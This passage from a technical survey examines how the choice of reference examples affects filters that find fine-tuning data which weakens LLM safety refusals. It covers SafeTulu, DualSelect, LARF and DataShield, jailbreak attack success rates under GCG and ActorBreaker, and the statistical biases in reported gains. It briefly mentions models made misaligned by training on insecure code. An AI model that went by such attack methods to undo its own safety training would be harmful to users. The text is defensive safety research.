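| Answers rewritten by the model being trained | 12.22% / 21.50% | 20.72% / 35.38% | 39.90% / 82.21% |
| Chosen by DataRx | 4.31% / 13.70% | 4.64% / 12.29% | 29.96% / 62.43% |

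Random BeaverTails examples left all three models less safe than adding no safety data. Keeping only refusals and balancing them by category more than halved the ASR for Llama and Qwen. Non-refusals labeled as safe therefore probably caused much of the drop in safety, but refusals from BeaverTails still did worse than refusals from Aegis.

Rewriting the answers narrowed the gap between the datasets from 52 points to 9 for Llama and from 36 to 15 for Qwen. For these two models, the gap seems to come more from the answers than from the requests. For Mistral, the gap narrowed only from 51 points to 42. Rewriting also made the Aegis examples less effective for all three models, so a model's own wording is not always better.

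For Llama, DataRx with BeaverTails has an ASR of 13.70% in one of the paper's tables and 17.19% in another, but this discrepancy is small compared with the difference between the datasets under random selection. DataRx also considers only refusals of harmful requests, and part of its lead over random selection comes from that restriction.

These results don't test Aegis or BeaverTails as sources of reference examples. Both datasets supply training examples, while the references behind the score always come from Circuit Breaker. Training on a mislabelled answer teaches the model to give that answer, whereas a mislabelled reference only weakens the contrast between harmful and safe references. BeaverTails might therefore work better as a source of references than the table suggests. However, Safety Optimal Transport (SOT) did very badly with safe answers from BeaverTails as its references,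 and labelling errors may have contributed.

### SafeTulu and its preference data

Reddy and colleagues ran the largest test of preference data as a reference source when they filtered Tulu 3 to make SafeTulu. Their harmful reference set was the 43,469 answers in PKU-SafeRLHF labeled unsafe, together with their prompts.

They computed a gradient for each reference and for all 939,343 Tulu 3 examples with Qwen 3 0.6B, a model smaller than any they later trained. To save time, they used only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the model. They chose four blocks after tests on a maths benchmark, where two gave clearly worse features and six or eight gave little improvement. They represented each layer's gradient with two vectors of 32 numbers each. Processing Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors.

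The filter then compared each candidate with the averages of several reference clusters and removed the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples. Reddy and colleagues trained four models on the remainder, with three random seeds each. The table shows ASR under the GCG attack, with standard errors. The fourth column shows results for their rebuilt version of He and colleagues' two-sided score.

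| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | Two-sided score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% ± 0.7 | 52.0% ± 2.1 | 46.3% ± 2.6 | 37.0% ± 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% ± 1.5 | 40.0% ± 0.6 | 35.3% ± 2.0 | 30.3% ± 0.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% ± 0.3 | 48.0% ± 1.0 | 49.0% ± 1.2 | 41.3% ± 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% ± 0.3 | 9.7% ± 0.7 | 9.3% ± 0.7 | 7.0% ± 0.6 |

SafeTulu lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of every model by at least 2.9 standard errors compared with the full dataset. Removing random examples did not lower the ASR of the three small models, so the smaller dataset cannot explain their improvement. For the 8B model, removing random examples lowered ASR by 2 points, compared with 4.7 points for SafeTulu.

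The team also used ActorBreaker, an attack that starts a conversation with harmless questions and steers it towards a harmful request. The gains were smaller. The rate fell from 43.0% to 36.3% for Qwen, from 42.7% to 39.7% for the small Llama, from 47.0% to 43.3% for Olmo and from 41.7% to 37.7% for the 8B model. Only the small Llama's drop is more than three standard errors from zero, but the rate fell for all four models.

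The references rank the most damaging data near the top, but removing data much further down the ranking stops helping. For Llama 3.2 1B, ASR was 35.0% after removing 5% of the data, 33.7% after removing 10% and 30.3% after removing 20%. Removing 40% brought it back up to 39.0%, about the same as with no filtering. Reddy and colleagues saw a similar reversal with their text judge and suggest that it had begun to remove data that supports safety.

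The signal in these references also carried over between model families, since a Qwen model scored the data and three of the four trained models belong to other families. But the three seeds repeat only the training, using the same references and ranking each time, so the standard errors don't measure how much the result would change with references from another source. Reddy and colleagues list this among their limitations. They call SafeRLHF a broad dataset and say they tested no other target set (their term for a reference set).

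### Why the rebuilt two-sided score did worse

For the two-sided baseline, Reddy et al. took the SafeRLHF prompts that have both an unsafe and a safe answer, and averaged the gradients of the unsafe answers and the safe answers separately. On Qwen, the baseline's ASR was 9 points higher than SafeTulu's. He et al. had found the same formula effective at picking out damaging data, but the three set-ups differ in many ways.

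| | Original two-sided score | Rebuilt version | SafeTulu filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful references | 10 from Pure-Bad | Unsafe SafeRLHF answers | 43,469 unsafe SafeRLHF answers |
| Safe references | Safe replies to the same requests | Safe SafeRLHF answers to the same prompts | None |
| Averaging | One average per set | One average per set | Several cluster averages |
| Part of the response scored | First 10 tokens | Not stated | Whole response |
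| Scoring model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Not stated | Qwen 3 0.6B |
| Candidates | Alpaca or Dolly | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3 |
| Test | Train on the top 100 | Remove the top 20% | Remove the top 20% |
| Harmful requests | Plain | With GCG or ActorBreaker | With GCG or ActorBreaker |

The last two columns share a source, so the gap between them is not evidence of whether SafeRLHF is better than Pure-Bad. That gap could come from differences in the safe set, the clusters, the part of the response scored or the scoring model. The gap between the first two columns has even more possible causes, including a candidate pool of nearly a million examples.

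The safe half of SafeRLHF is by itself a plausible cause. Safe answers in preference data may discuss the topic responsibly or suggest a legal alternative instead of refusing. If many do, the contrast between the harmful and safe examples partly separates harmful help from harmless help, but the filter needs to separate compliance from refusal. The filter would then keep harmless-looking candidates because their helpfulness makes them resemble the safe examples.

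Two reruns would narrow this down. The first would replace the safe SafeRLHF answers with refusals of the same prompts and keep the rest of the baseline unchanged. The second would run the SafeTulu filter with references from another source, such as Pure-Bad, after cutting SafeRLHF to the same number of examples.

### The model's own bad answers

Using the trained model's own bad answers removes the mismatch in wording, and for gradients it has an exact justification. Let $B$ be the set of bad answers to a request $x$, and let $P(B)$ be the probability that the model gives one of them. If a judge samples answers from the model and keeps only those in $B$, the average gradient of their log-probabilities is

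$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\in B\big] = \frac{\sum_{y\in B} p(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)}{P(B)} = \frac{\nabla P(B)}{P(B)} = \nabla\log P(B).$$

The middle step uses $p\,\nabla\log p = \nabla p$. The loss is the negative log-probability, so a small training step on a candidate with a positive inner product raises $P(B)$. These references predict how often the model misbehaves on those requests, which is much closer to what ASR measures than the loss on particular answers, the only thing ordinary references predict.

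The result holds only if the gradients are computed on the same model that generated the answers. It also requires many samples and the full log-probability of each answer, without the averaging over tokens and the normalisation that filters usually apply.

An aligned model gives few bad answers, so it is hard to collect harmful reference examples from it. A developer could take them from a copy whose safety training has already failed, but the formula would then describe that copy, not the original model.

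The same algebra shows a weakness in using a model's own refusals as reference examples. Their average gradient estimates the change in the probability of refusing. When that probability is already close to 1, the true average is close to zero, and the average over a small sample mostly reflects the refusals' wording. Normalising would then amplify this noise. Activations do not have this problem, because a feature can be large even when the model is nearly certain of its answer.

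Reddy and colleagues came close to the ideal set-up in their test with insecure code, where each misaligned model supplied both the reference answers and the gradients. They then swapped the answers, using each model's gradients to compare the code with the other model's misaligned answers. The table adds these results to the earlier AUC figures, where 0.5 is chance. The misaligned models generated all the reference answers, including those used in the last two rows.

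| Model that supplied the gradients | Answers from its own family | Answers from the other family |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after training on insecure code | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, after training on insecure code | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral, before that training | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Qwen, before that training | 0.552 | 0.535 |

The Mistral model separated secure from insecure code almost as well with Qwen's answers as with its own. With Mistral's answers, the Qwen model ranked the secure example higher about three times in four. That is further from chance than its result with its own answers, but in the wrong direction, so a filter built this way would have removed mostly secure code.

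Its gradients evidently did distinguish the two kinds of code, but using Mistral's answers as references gave the difference the wrong sign. Something in Mistral's wording or format may have resembled the secure examples more closely, and because the score used only harmful references, it couldn't cancel out the effect of Mistral's style. Adding well-behaved answers from Mistral as a safe set would test that explanation. The swap may also have changed which questions the references covered, since the judge kept only misaligned answers and the two models could have misbehaved on different questions.

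These results seem to conflict with SafeTulu, where one small Qwen model and a fixed set of answers worked for several families. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the more indirect link in the insecure-code test depends more on the model and its state. Their results for Qwen coding models that were not trained on insecure code support this. The AUC was barely above chance, at 0.507, for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, which is about the size of the model that scored Tulu 3 successfully. It reached 0.590 at 14 billion parameters and fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

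### References chosen to suit the task

The filters described so far all compare candidates with references chosen in advance. In *Two to Tango*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that different training tasks damage different parts of a model's safety, so the references should depend on the task. Their method, DualSelect, chooses a new set of references at the start of each epoch from a pool of safety prompts with safe answers.

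It scores each possible reference $j$ by

$$a_j = \ell_j - \frac{\mu}{\lambda}\cos(g_j, g_{\text{task}}),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on the safe answer, $g_j$ is its gradient, $g_{\text{task}}$ is the recent average gradient of the task data, and $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are fixed weights. The score is high when the model gives the safe answer a low probability and the task pushes that probability down further. DualSelect keeps the top 10%. Within each batch, it then prefers task examples that have a low loss and gradients similar to those of the chosen references, and keeps enough of them to cover about 90% of the response tokens. Finally, it adds a fifth of the average reference gradient to each training update.

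Chen and colleagues tested different references while keeping everything else, including the task examples, fixed. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe examples. The safety score is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model, averaged over two safety tests.

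| References | Changed during training | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 80.83 |
| Random | Yes | 81.71 |
| Highest loss | No | 82.94 |
| High loss and average conflict with the task | No | 84.48 |
| High loss and agreement with the task | Yes | 83.86 |
| High loss and conflict with the current task direction (DualSelect) | Yes | 87.98 |

DualSelect's references beat the best fixed set by 3.5 points and a fixed random set by about 7. These are averages over three seeds, reported without spreads, but the full method varied by only 0.16 points in the main results, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison may still favour DualSelect a little, because the fixed task examples were ones DualSelect had selected using its own references.

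The larger limitation for a filter is that every row used the same data, so the references in this experiment could affect only the updates. When Chen and colleagues switched off the correction to the updates and used the references only to select data, the score was 82.36, but they did not compare different references in that setting. About a fifth of the training data was also potentially unsafe on its face, so the results may not carry over to harmless-looking examples.

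Chen and colleagues also report that the reference sets chosen for different batches overlapped by 0.19, compared with 0.010 for random sets. They measure overlap as the number of shared references divided by the number that appear in either set. By that definition, two random sets that each contain a tenth of the pool should overlap by about 0.05. If the diagnostic used sets of that size, the published figure for random sets is too low, though 0.19 is still well above chance. Two batches would then share about a third of their references, which is consistent with each set having one part that every task needs and another that varies.

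Selecting references for high loss could bring back the problem of wording unlike the model's own. A safe answer can have a high loss because the model has become less likely to refuse, or because another writer phrased the refusal in a way the model wouldn't. Selecting by loss alone improved on fixed random references by only 2 points, so most of DualSelect's advantage came from measuring conflict with the task and updating the references.

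The paper offers a variant that uses prompts without written answers. It measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those it made before fine-tuning, so the model has no outside writer to imitate. But that distance and its gradient are both zero before training. A filter that scores all its data in advance would therefore get no signal from these references unless the model were first trained briefly on the task.

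## How reference choice biases reported gains

A paper on a filter usually reports a gain over an alternative, such as another filter or random selection. The choice of references can inflate or hide that gain even when every figure is correct. For example, one method may have better-suited references than the other, or the test requests may cover the same topics as the references.

### Different references for different methods

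Li and colleagues used the same 100 reference pairs for the gradient score as for LARF, but for SEAL, the trained ranker, they used BlueORCA, a large instruction corpus.

LARF's pairs contrast compliance with refusal for the same harmful request. SEAL's instruction corpus presumably consists mostly of helpful answers to ordinary requests, so SEAL may have learned more about answer quality than about refusal. LARF's lead over SEAL could therefore come from the references or from the ranking method. SEAL's ranker needs far more than 100 training examples, but a fairer test could have trained it on a large set of refusals.

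The SEAL figures also seem to contain a copying error. Li and colleagues trained models on the examples each method ranked most dangerous and on those it ranked least dangerous, then measured the attack success rate (ASR) for three models, two datasets and three benchmarks. For SEAL, each of the 18 ASRs is the same for both sets of examples. Zhang and colleagues' tables don't provide an independent check, because they give nearly the same SEAL figures for their own selection tests, even though most of their results for other methods differ from Li and colleagues'.

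The comparison with the gradient score is fairer because both methods used the same references. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4 after training on the top or bottom 1,000 Alpaca examples.

| Model | Random | Gradient score, top / bottom | LARF, top / bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 25.00% | 49.00% / 4.25% | 52.00% / 0.75% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 22.50% | 11.00% / 2.50% | 49.50% / 0.25% |
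| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.50% | 44.50% / 7.75% | 44.50% / 0.25% |

The gradient score's top-ranked examples did nearly as much damage as LARF's for Llama3 and the same amount for Qwen. For Llama3.1, its top examples did more damage than its bottom ones but less than random data, so the most damaging examples must have been in the middle of the ranking. The top examples for Llama3.1 also did less damage than random data on the other two benchmarks, with 12.50% against 18.50% on HarmBench and 3.10% against 8.97% on HEx-PHI.

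Both methods used the same reference pairs on Llama3.1, so unequal references cannot explain LARF's lead. But the same pairs may suit one method better than the other, so the result does not show that gradients are a worse feature in general. LARF uses the activation at the end of the whole answer, while the gradient score covers only the first 10 tokens. A harmful answer that opens with a disclaimer could therefore be a good reference for LARF and a poor one for the gradient score. Running both methods with LARF's pairs and again with the 10 pairs that He and colleagues used would show whether the result depends on the references.

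When Zhang and colleagues reran the comparison for Llama3.1 on Alpaca, the gap between the gradient score and LARF shrank from 38.5 points to less than 10. The gradient score's top examples gave an ASR of 28.50%, and LARF's gave 38.25%. Zhang and colleagues do not say which references they used for the gradient score. Different references could explain its improvement, but LARF's figure also changed by 11 points, and the training settings were not identical.

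The random baseline can change a reported gain just as much. For Llama3.1 on Dolly, LARF's top examples gave almost the same ASR in Li and colleagues' experiment (84.00%) as in Zhang and colleagues' (82.75%). Random data gave 54.00% in the first and 21.50% in the second, so LARF's gain over random was 30 points in the first and 61 in the second. Zhang and colleagues' random baseline needs checking, because its HEx-PHI figures are the same for Alpaca and Dolly in all three models.

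### Overlap between references and tests

A filter may look more general than it is if its references and test requests share topics, authors, or some of the same requests. In the earlier model of shared and topic-specific signals, a filter with fraud references detects data that weakens refusals of fraud more easily than data that weakens other refusals. Both signals raise the filter's score on a test with the same topics, so that score is little evidence of how well the filter works on harms that the references leave out.

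The table traces the connections between the main collections.

| Reference source | Test requests | Known connection |
|---|---|---|
| Pure-Bad (He and colleagues) | AdvBench | Both include requests about crime |
| Pure-Bad (DataShield) | HEx-PHI | Both come from the same paper by Qi and colleagues |
| Circuit Breaker data (LARF) | DirectHarm4, HarmBench and HEx-PHI | The reference categories broadly cover those of all three |

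Pure-Bad's requests come from prompts that Anthropic collected when testing its models for harmful behaviour. There is no evidence that any of them also appear in AdvBench or HEx-PHI. It is also unknown whether PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of SafeTulu's references, shares requests with DirectHarm4 or with JailbreakBench, another public collection of harmful requests. A search for exact and near-duplicates would settle this with little effort.

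If common authorship favoured DataShield, its lead over LARF should be largest on HEx-PHI. In Zhang and colleagues' selection tests, the average lead over the six combinations of model and dataset was largest there, at 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 on DirectHarm4 and 6.4 on HarmBench. But in their removal tests the average lead was largest on HarmBench, at 6.1 points, compared with 4.8 on HEx-PHI and 3.8 on DirectHarm4. There is therefore little sign that common authorship consistently favoured DataShield.

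LARF has the clearest topic overlap between references and benchmarks. Li and colleagues say that its 20 reference categories broadly cover the harms in their three benchmarks. Judging by their names, eight of the categories each match one of DirectHarm4's four topics (malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation). Three categories are versions of "illegal activities," with five pairs each, so that topic has 15 of the 100 pairs.

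Covering the expected harms is sensible in a working filter, but it may have favored LARF in the comparison with SEAL, and it leaves LARF's performance on other harms unknown. It does not bias the comparison between LARF and the gradient score, because both used the same pairs.

Including a type of harm in the reference set doesn't guarantee that training on the selected examples will affect it. When Li and colleagues trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked highest, the attack success rate rose markedly for adult content, political campaigning, disinformation and phishing. It didn't change significantly for physical harm or illegal activities, even though the reference set included both.

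This breakdown also makes the choice of benchmark important. DirectHarm4 deliberately covers topics on which fine-tuned models often fail, including disinformation and phishing. When Llama3 was fine-tuned on Alpaca examples, LARF's selection led to an ASR 27 points higher than random selection on DirectHarm4 and about 20 points higher on HEx-PHI.

The judge can also overlap with a method. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as one of their baseline filters and to judge the trained models' answers. Training on the responses that Llama Guard rates as most unsafe could teach a model to give the kinds of answers Llama Guard flags, which would make the baseline look better at finding damaging data than it is. On Dolly, the Llama Guard baseline slightly outperformed LARF for Llama3 (82.50% against 81.50%) and Qwen (80.00% against 76.00%). Judging the same answers with a second model would show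 whether the overlap affected these results.

### What the error bars leave out

He and colleagues report standard deviations for their filter across five training seeds but only one reference set. They also found that sampling the model's answers at random changed the results by about 2 points or less.

The random baseline averages five random selections of data, so the standard deviation shown by its error bars, unlike the filter's, includes variation from data selection as well as from training.

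To see how much this can matter, write the measured ASR for reference draw $d$ and training seed $s$ as

$$\text{ASR}_{ds} = \mu + D_d + E_{ds}.$$

A draw is one particular sample of reference examples from a source. Here $\mu$ is the average result for that source, $D_d$ is the effect of the draw, with standard deviation $\sigma_D$, and $E_{ds}$ is the effect of the seed, with standard deviation $\sigma_E$. If an experiment uses $m$ draws with $k$ seeds each, the standard error of its average is

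$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{mk}}.$$

No filter study appears to have measured $\sigma_D$, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between draws and 5 points between seeds. With five seeds on a single draw, the standard error would appear to be $5/\sqrt5 = 2.2$ points, but it would actually be $\sqrt{100 + 25/5} = 10.2$ points. A range of two apparent standard errors on either side of the result would contain $\mu$ only about a third of the time.

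| Draws | Seeds per draw | Training runs | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10.2 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 4.6 points |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 2.2 points |

Adding seeds barely reduces the error, but spreading the same five runs over five draws of reference examples halves it. With this much variation between draws, the 26-point gap that He and colleagues found between references on illegal activities and references on hate speech would be about 1.7 standard errors, instead of more than four.

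Comparisons between two filters can be less biased. If both filters use the same draw of references and it affects their results equally, $D_d$ cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. It does not cancel if the draw favors one filter or if each filter uses its own references.

### Choosing the best reference set

A researcher who tries several reference sets and reports the best one introduces another bias. As another illustration, suppose that five sets are equally good, but their measured results on one benchmark vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of five independent normal results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen set would appear about 11.6 points better than a typical one. With 20 sets, the gap would average about 18.7 points.

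If some reference sets are better than others, part of the winning set's advantage is real. But retraining with that set and testing on the same benchmark cannot show how much, because the set may just suit those test requests. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the set on one collection of harmful requests and reporting its results on another.

He and colleagues compared their default harm topic, kind of refusal, number of harmful examples and number of response tokens with alternatives. The default gave the highest ASR in all four comparisons, which all used AdvBench. They do not say whether they fixed the defaults before seeing the results, so their main figures could be somewhat too high. Li and colleagues avoided this problem because they chose LARF's layer using refusals of harmless prompts and only afterwards checked the choice on the harmful benchmarks.

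### Large selection gains and small removal gains

LARF's gains are much larger in selection tests than in removal tests. Its top 1,000 Alpaca or Dolly examples raised ASR on DirectHarm4 above the random baseline by an average of 26 points across the three models. The table gives ASR on DirectHarm4 in the removal tests, where each method removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples and the baseline removed 2,000 at random.

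| Training data | Model | Random | LARF | Gradient score | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder (code) | Llama3-8B | 28.00% | 22.00% | 25.25% | 31.00% |
| Magicoder (code) | Llama3.1-8B | 14.50% | 10.25% | 10.75% | 11.00% |
| Magicoder (code) | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.50% | 31.50% | 33.25% | 35.50% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | Llama3-8B | 29.25% | 28.75% | 32.75% | 27.75% |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | Llama3.1-8B | 11.00% | 10.25% | 20.50% | 18.00% |
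| PubMedQA (medicine) | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.75% | 20.50% | 22.50% | 23.00% |
| MetaMath (maths) | Llama3-8B | 18.75% | 18.00% | 18.00% | 19.50% |
| MetaMath (maths) | Llama3.1-8B | 14.50% | 14.50% | 16.50% | 15.75% |
| MetaMath (maths) | Qwen2.5-7B | 26.25% | 25.50% | 25.50% | 25.50% |

LARF lowered ASR by an average of 2.7 points compared with random removal. The average change was close to zero for the gradient score and SEAL. LARF's gains averaged 5.4 points on code, 2.2 on medical questions and 0.5 on maths. LARF and random removal gave the same ASR for Llama3.1 on MetaMath, although Li and colleagues say that LARF reduced ASR in every combination of model and dataset.

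Some of these gains amount to very few answers. DirectHarm4 results come in steps of 0.25 points, which implies 400 test requests, so the fall from 18.75% to 18.00% for Llama3 on MetaMath is a difference of three requests. Li and colleagues averaged three runs for the random baseline but reported no spread for any method, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

Results on larger models were similarly mixed. Removing LARF's top-ranked examples from PubMedQA lowered ASR from 56.50% to 55.75% for Llama3-70B and from 36.50% to 36.00% for Qwen2.5-32B. For Qwen2.5-72B, ASR fell from 26.25% to 20.25%.

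The averages of 26 and 2.7 points are not directly comparable because the two kinds of test had different set-ups. The removal results also omit the original models' ASR under the same judge, so they do not show how much damage there was to prevent.

Response length may inflate the selection gains. For Llama3 on Dolly, LARF's top 1,000 responses averaged 320 tokens, compared with 75 for the whole dataset and 14 for the bottom 1,000. The random baseline therefore contained less than a quarter as much response text as the top selection. Long responses may themselves weaken refusals, in which case selecting them is correct, but a developer could do that with a word count instead of reference examples. Comparing LARF's selection with random examples of the same length would show what the references add beyond length.

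Zhang and colleagues measured larger gains from removal, but they compared against training with no filter. For Qwen on Alpaca, removing the 20% of examples that DataShield ranked most dangerous lowered the ASR on DirectHarm4 from 61.75% to 26.75%. Training on less data could account for part of this 35-point fall but is unlikely to explain all of it, because removing random examples in the SafeTulu experiments changed the ASR under the GCG attack only slightly, from a 2-point fall to a 4-point rise. The Dolly result for Qwen is less reliable because its unfiltered baseline has the same figures on all three benchmarks as Llama3 with the gradient score, so at least one of the two rows is probably wrong.

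### Finding damaging data without harmful references

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) found damaging data without comparing it with harmful examples. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations to group similar Alpaca examples into 20 clusters. They chose a cluster containing list questions and fine-tuned the model on 100 random examples from it.

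For comparison, they trained the model on the 100 examples closest to harmful references, following He and colleagues' one-sided activation method. They tested both models on HEx-PHI. The table shows the share of answers that a moderation model classified as harmful.

| Dataset | Closest to harmful references | From a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 40.67% | 56.33% |
| Dolly | 52.33% | 68.67% |

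The cluster examples did about 16 points more damage on both datasets. Hsiung and colleagues conclude that training on very similar examples makes a model overfit to them and lose its earlier safety training, whether or not the examples are lists. The Alpaca test does not separate the effect of similarity from the effect of list format, because the cluster they chose contained lists. Training on equally tight clusters of prose or code would separate the two.

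The experiment also depends partly on harmful references. Hsiung and colleagues knew that lists were damaging because He and colleagues had found this using a filter based on harmful examples. The clustering therefore only had to recover a format already known to be damaging.

The comparison is still a useful control. All of the top Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected with activations were lists or bullet points, so a filter has to beat a plain selection of lists to show that its references add anything. Their activation score did, with an ASR of 71.0% compared with 39.4% for 100 random list examples. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiment, however, the cluster did better than the references.

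Several differences could explain the disagreement. He and colleagues found their lists with keywords such as "Give a list of," and those examples may be less alike than the members of one cluster. The two teams also used different test requests and judges. Hsiung and colleagues describe the method as using 100 harmful references, while He and colleagues used 10 from a single category by default. Hsiung and colleagues do not report the spread across training runs or a random baseline for this comparison. Their result is a reason for caution about one-sided activation scores, but it does not show how a cluster would compare with LARF or DataShield, which also use refusals.

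The same paper gives a reason to test filters on several models. Hsiung and colleagues gave copies of Llama-2-7B different safety training, then fine-tuned each copy on Alpaca. With 5,000 safety examples, the model gave harmful answers 44.67% of the time when the examples were those most similar to Alpaca, and 39.67% when they were the least similar. With 1,000 examples, the figures were 48.33% and 45.33%, but randomly chosen examples gave 56.33%, higher than both, so the pattern is not consistent. If the pattern holds, the damage a fine-tuning example does depends partly on the model's safety training, and no reference set contains information about that.

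### A test that varies the references

To measure the effect of the references directly, a study could start with 10,000 candidate examples and two large sources of reference pairs, such as Circuit Breaker data and PKU-SafeRLHF, with refusals written for the second. The researchers would label the harmful requests in both sources with the same 10 harm categories and remove any that also appear in the test.

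The researchers draw five reference sets of 80 pairs from each source. Each set leaves out two categories and takes 10 pairs from each of the other eight, so that each category is missing from exactly one of the five sets. Every filter in the study uses the same 10 sets. The researchers choose the layer, cut-off and any other settings using a separate collection of harmful requests.

Before any training, they compare which 2,000 of the 10,000 examples each reference set would remove. This takes little compute, because a filter can compute the candidates' features once and reuse them with every reference set. Two unrelated selections of 2,000 would share about 400 examples by chance. If two selections share 1,800, the remaining datasets of 8,000 have 7,800 examples in common, and any difference in safety after training is likely to be small. Li and colleagues similarly compared the selections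 from different layers, but not those from different reference sets.

The researchers then train on what remains after each cut. With three filters and one seed per reference set, this takes 30 runs for each model and dataset. Four extra seeds on one set per filter add 12 runs and give an estimate of the spread between seeds. Three baselines with five runs each bring the total to 57:

- no filtering
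- removal of 2,000 random examples
- removal of 2,000 random examples with the same mix of response lengths as the filters' cuts

The researchers should report ASR separately for each harm category, with about 200 requests in each. For every category, they can compare the one reference set that leaves it out with the four from the same source that include it. A single comparison would be noisy, but averaging over 10 categories and two sources would show whether a filter protects against harms missing from its references.

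The main result for each filter would be its difference from random removal, reported for each reference set and on average. If a filter removes mostly different examples with each reference set but the gains are similar, many different cuts work about equally well, and the choice of references matters less than the low overlap suggests. If the gains vary more between reference sets than between random seeds, a result from a single reference set doesn't reliably show how well the filter works.
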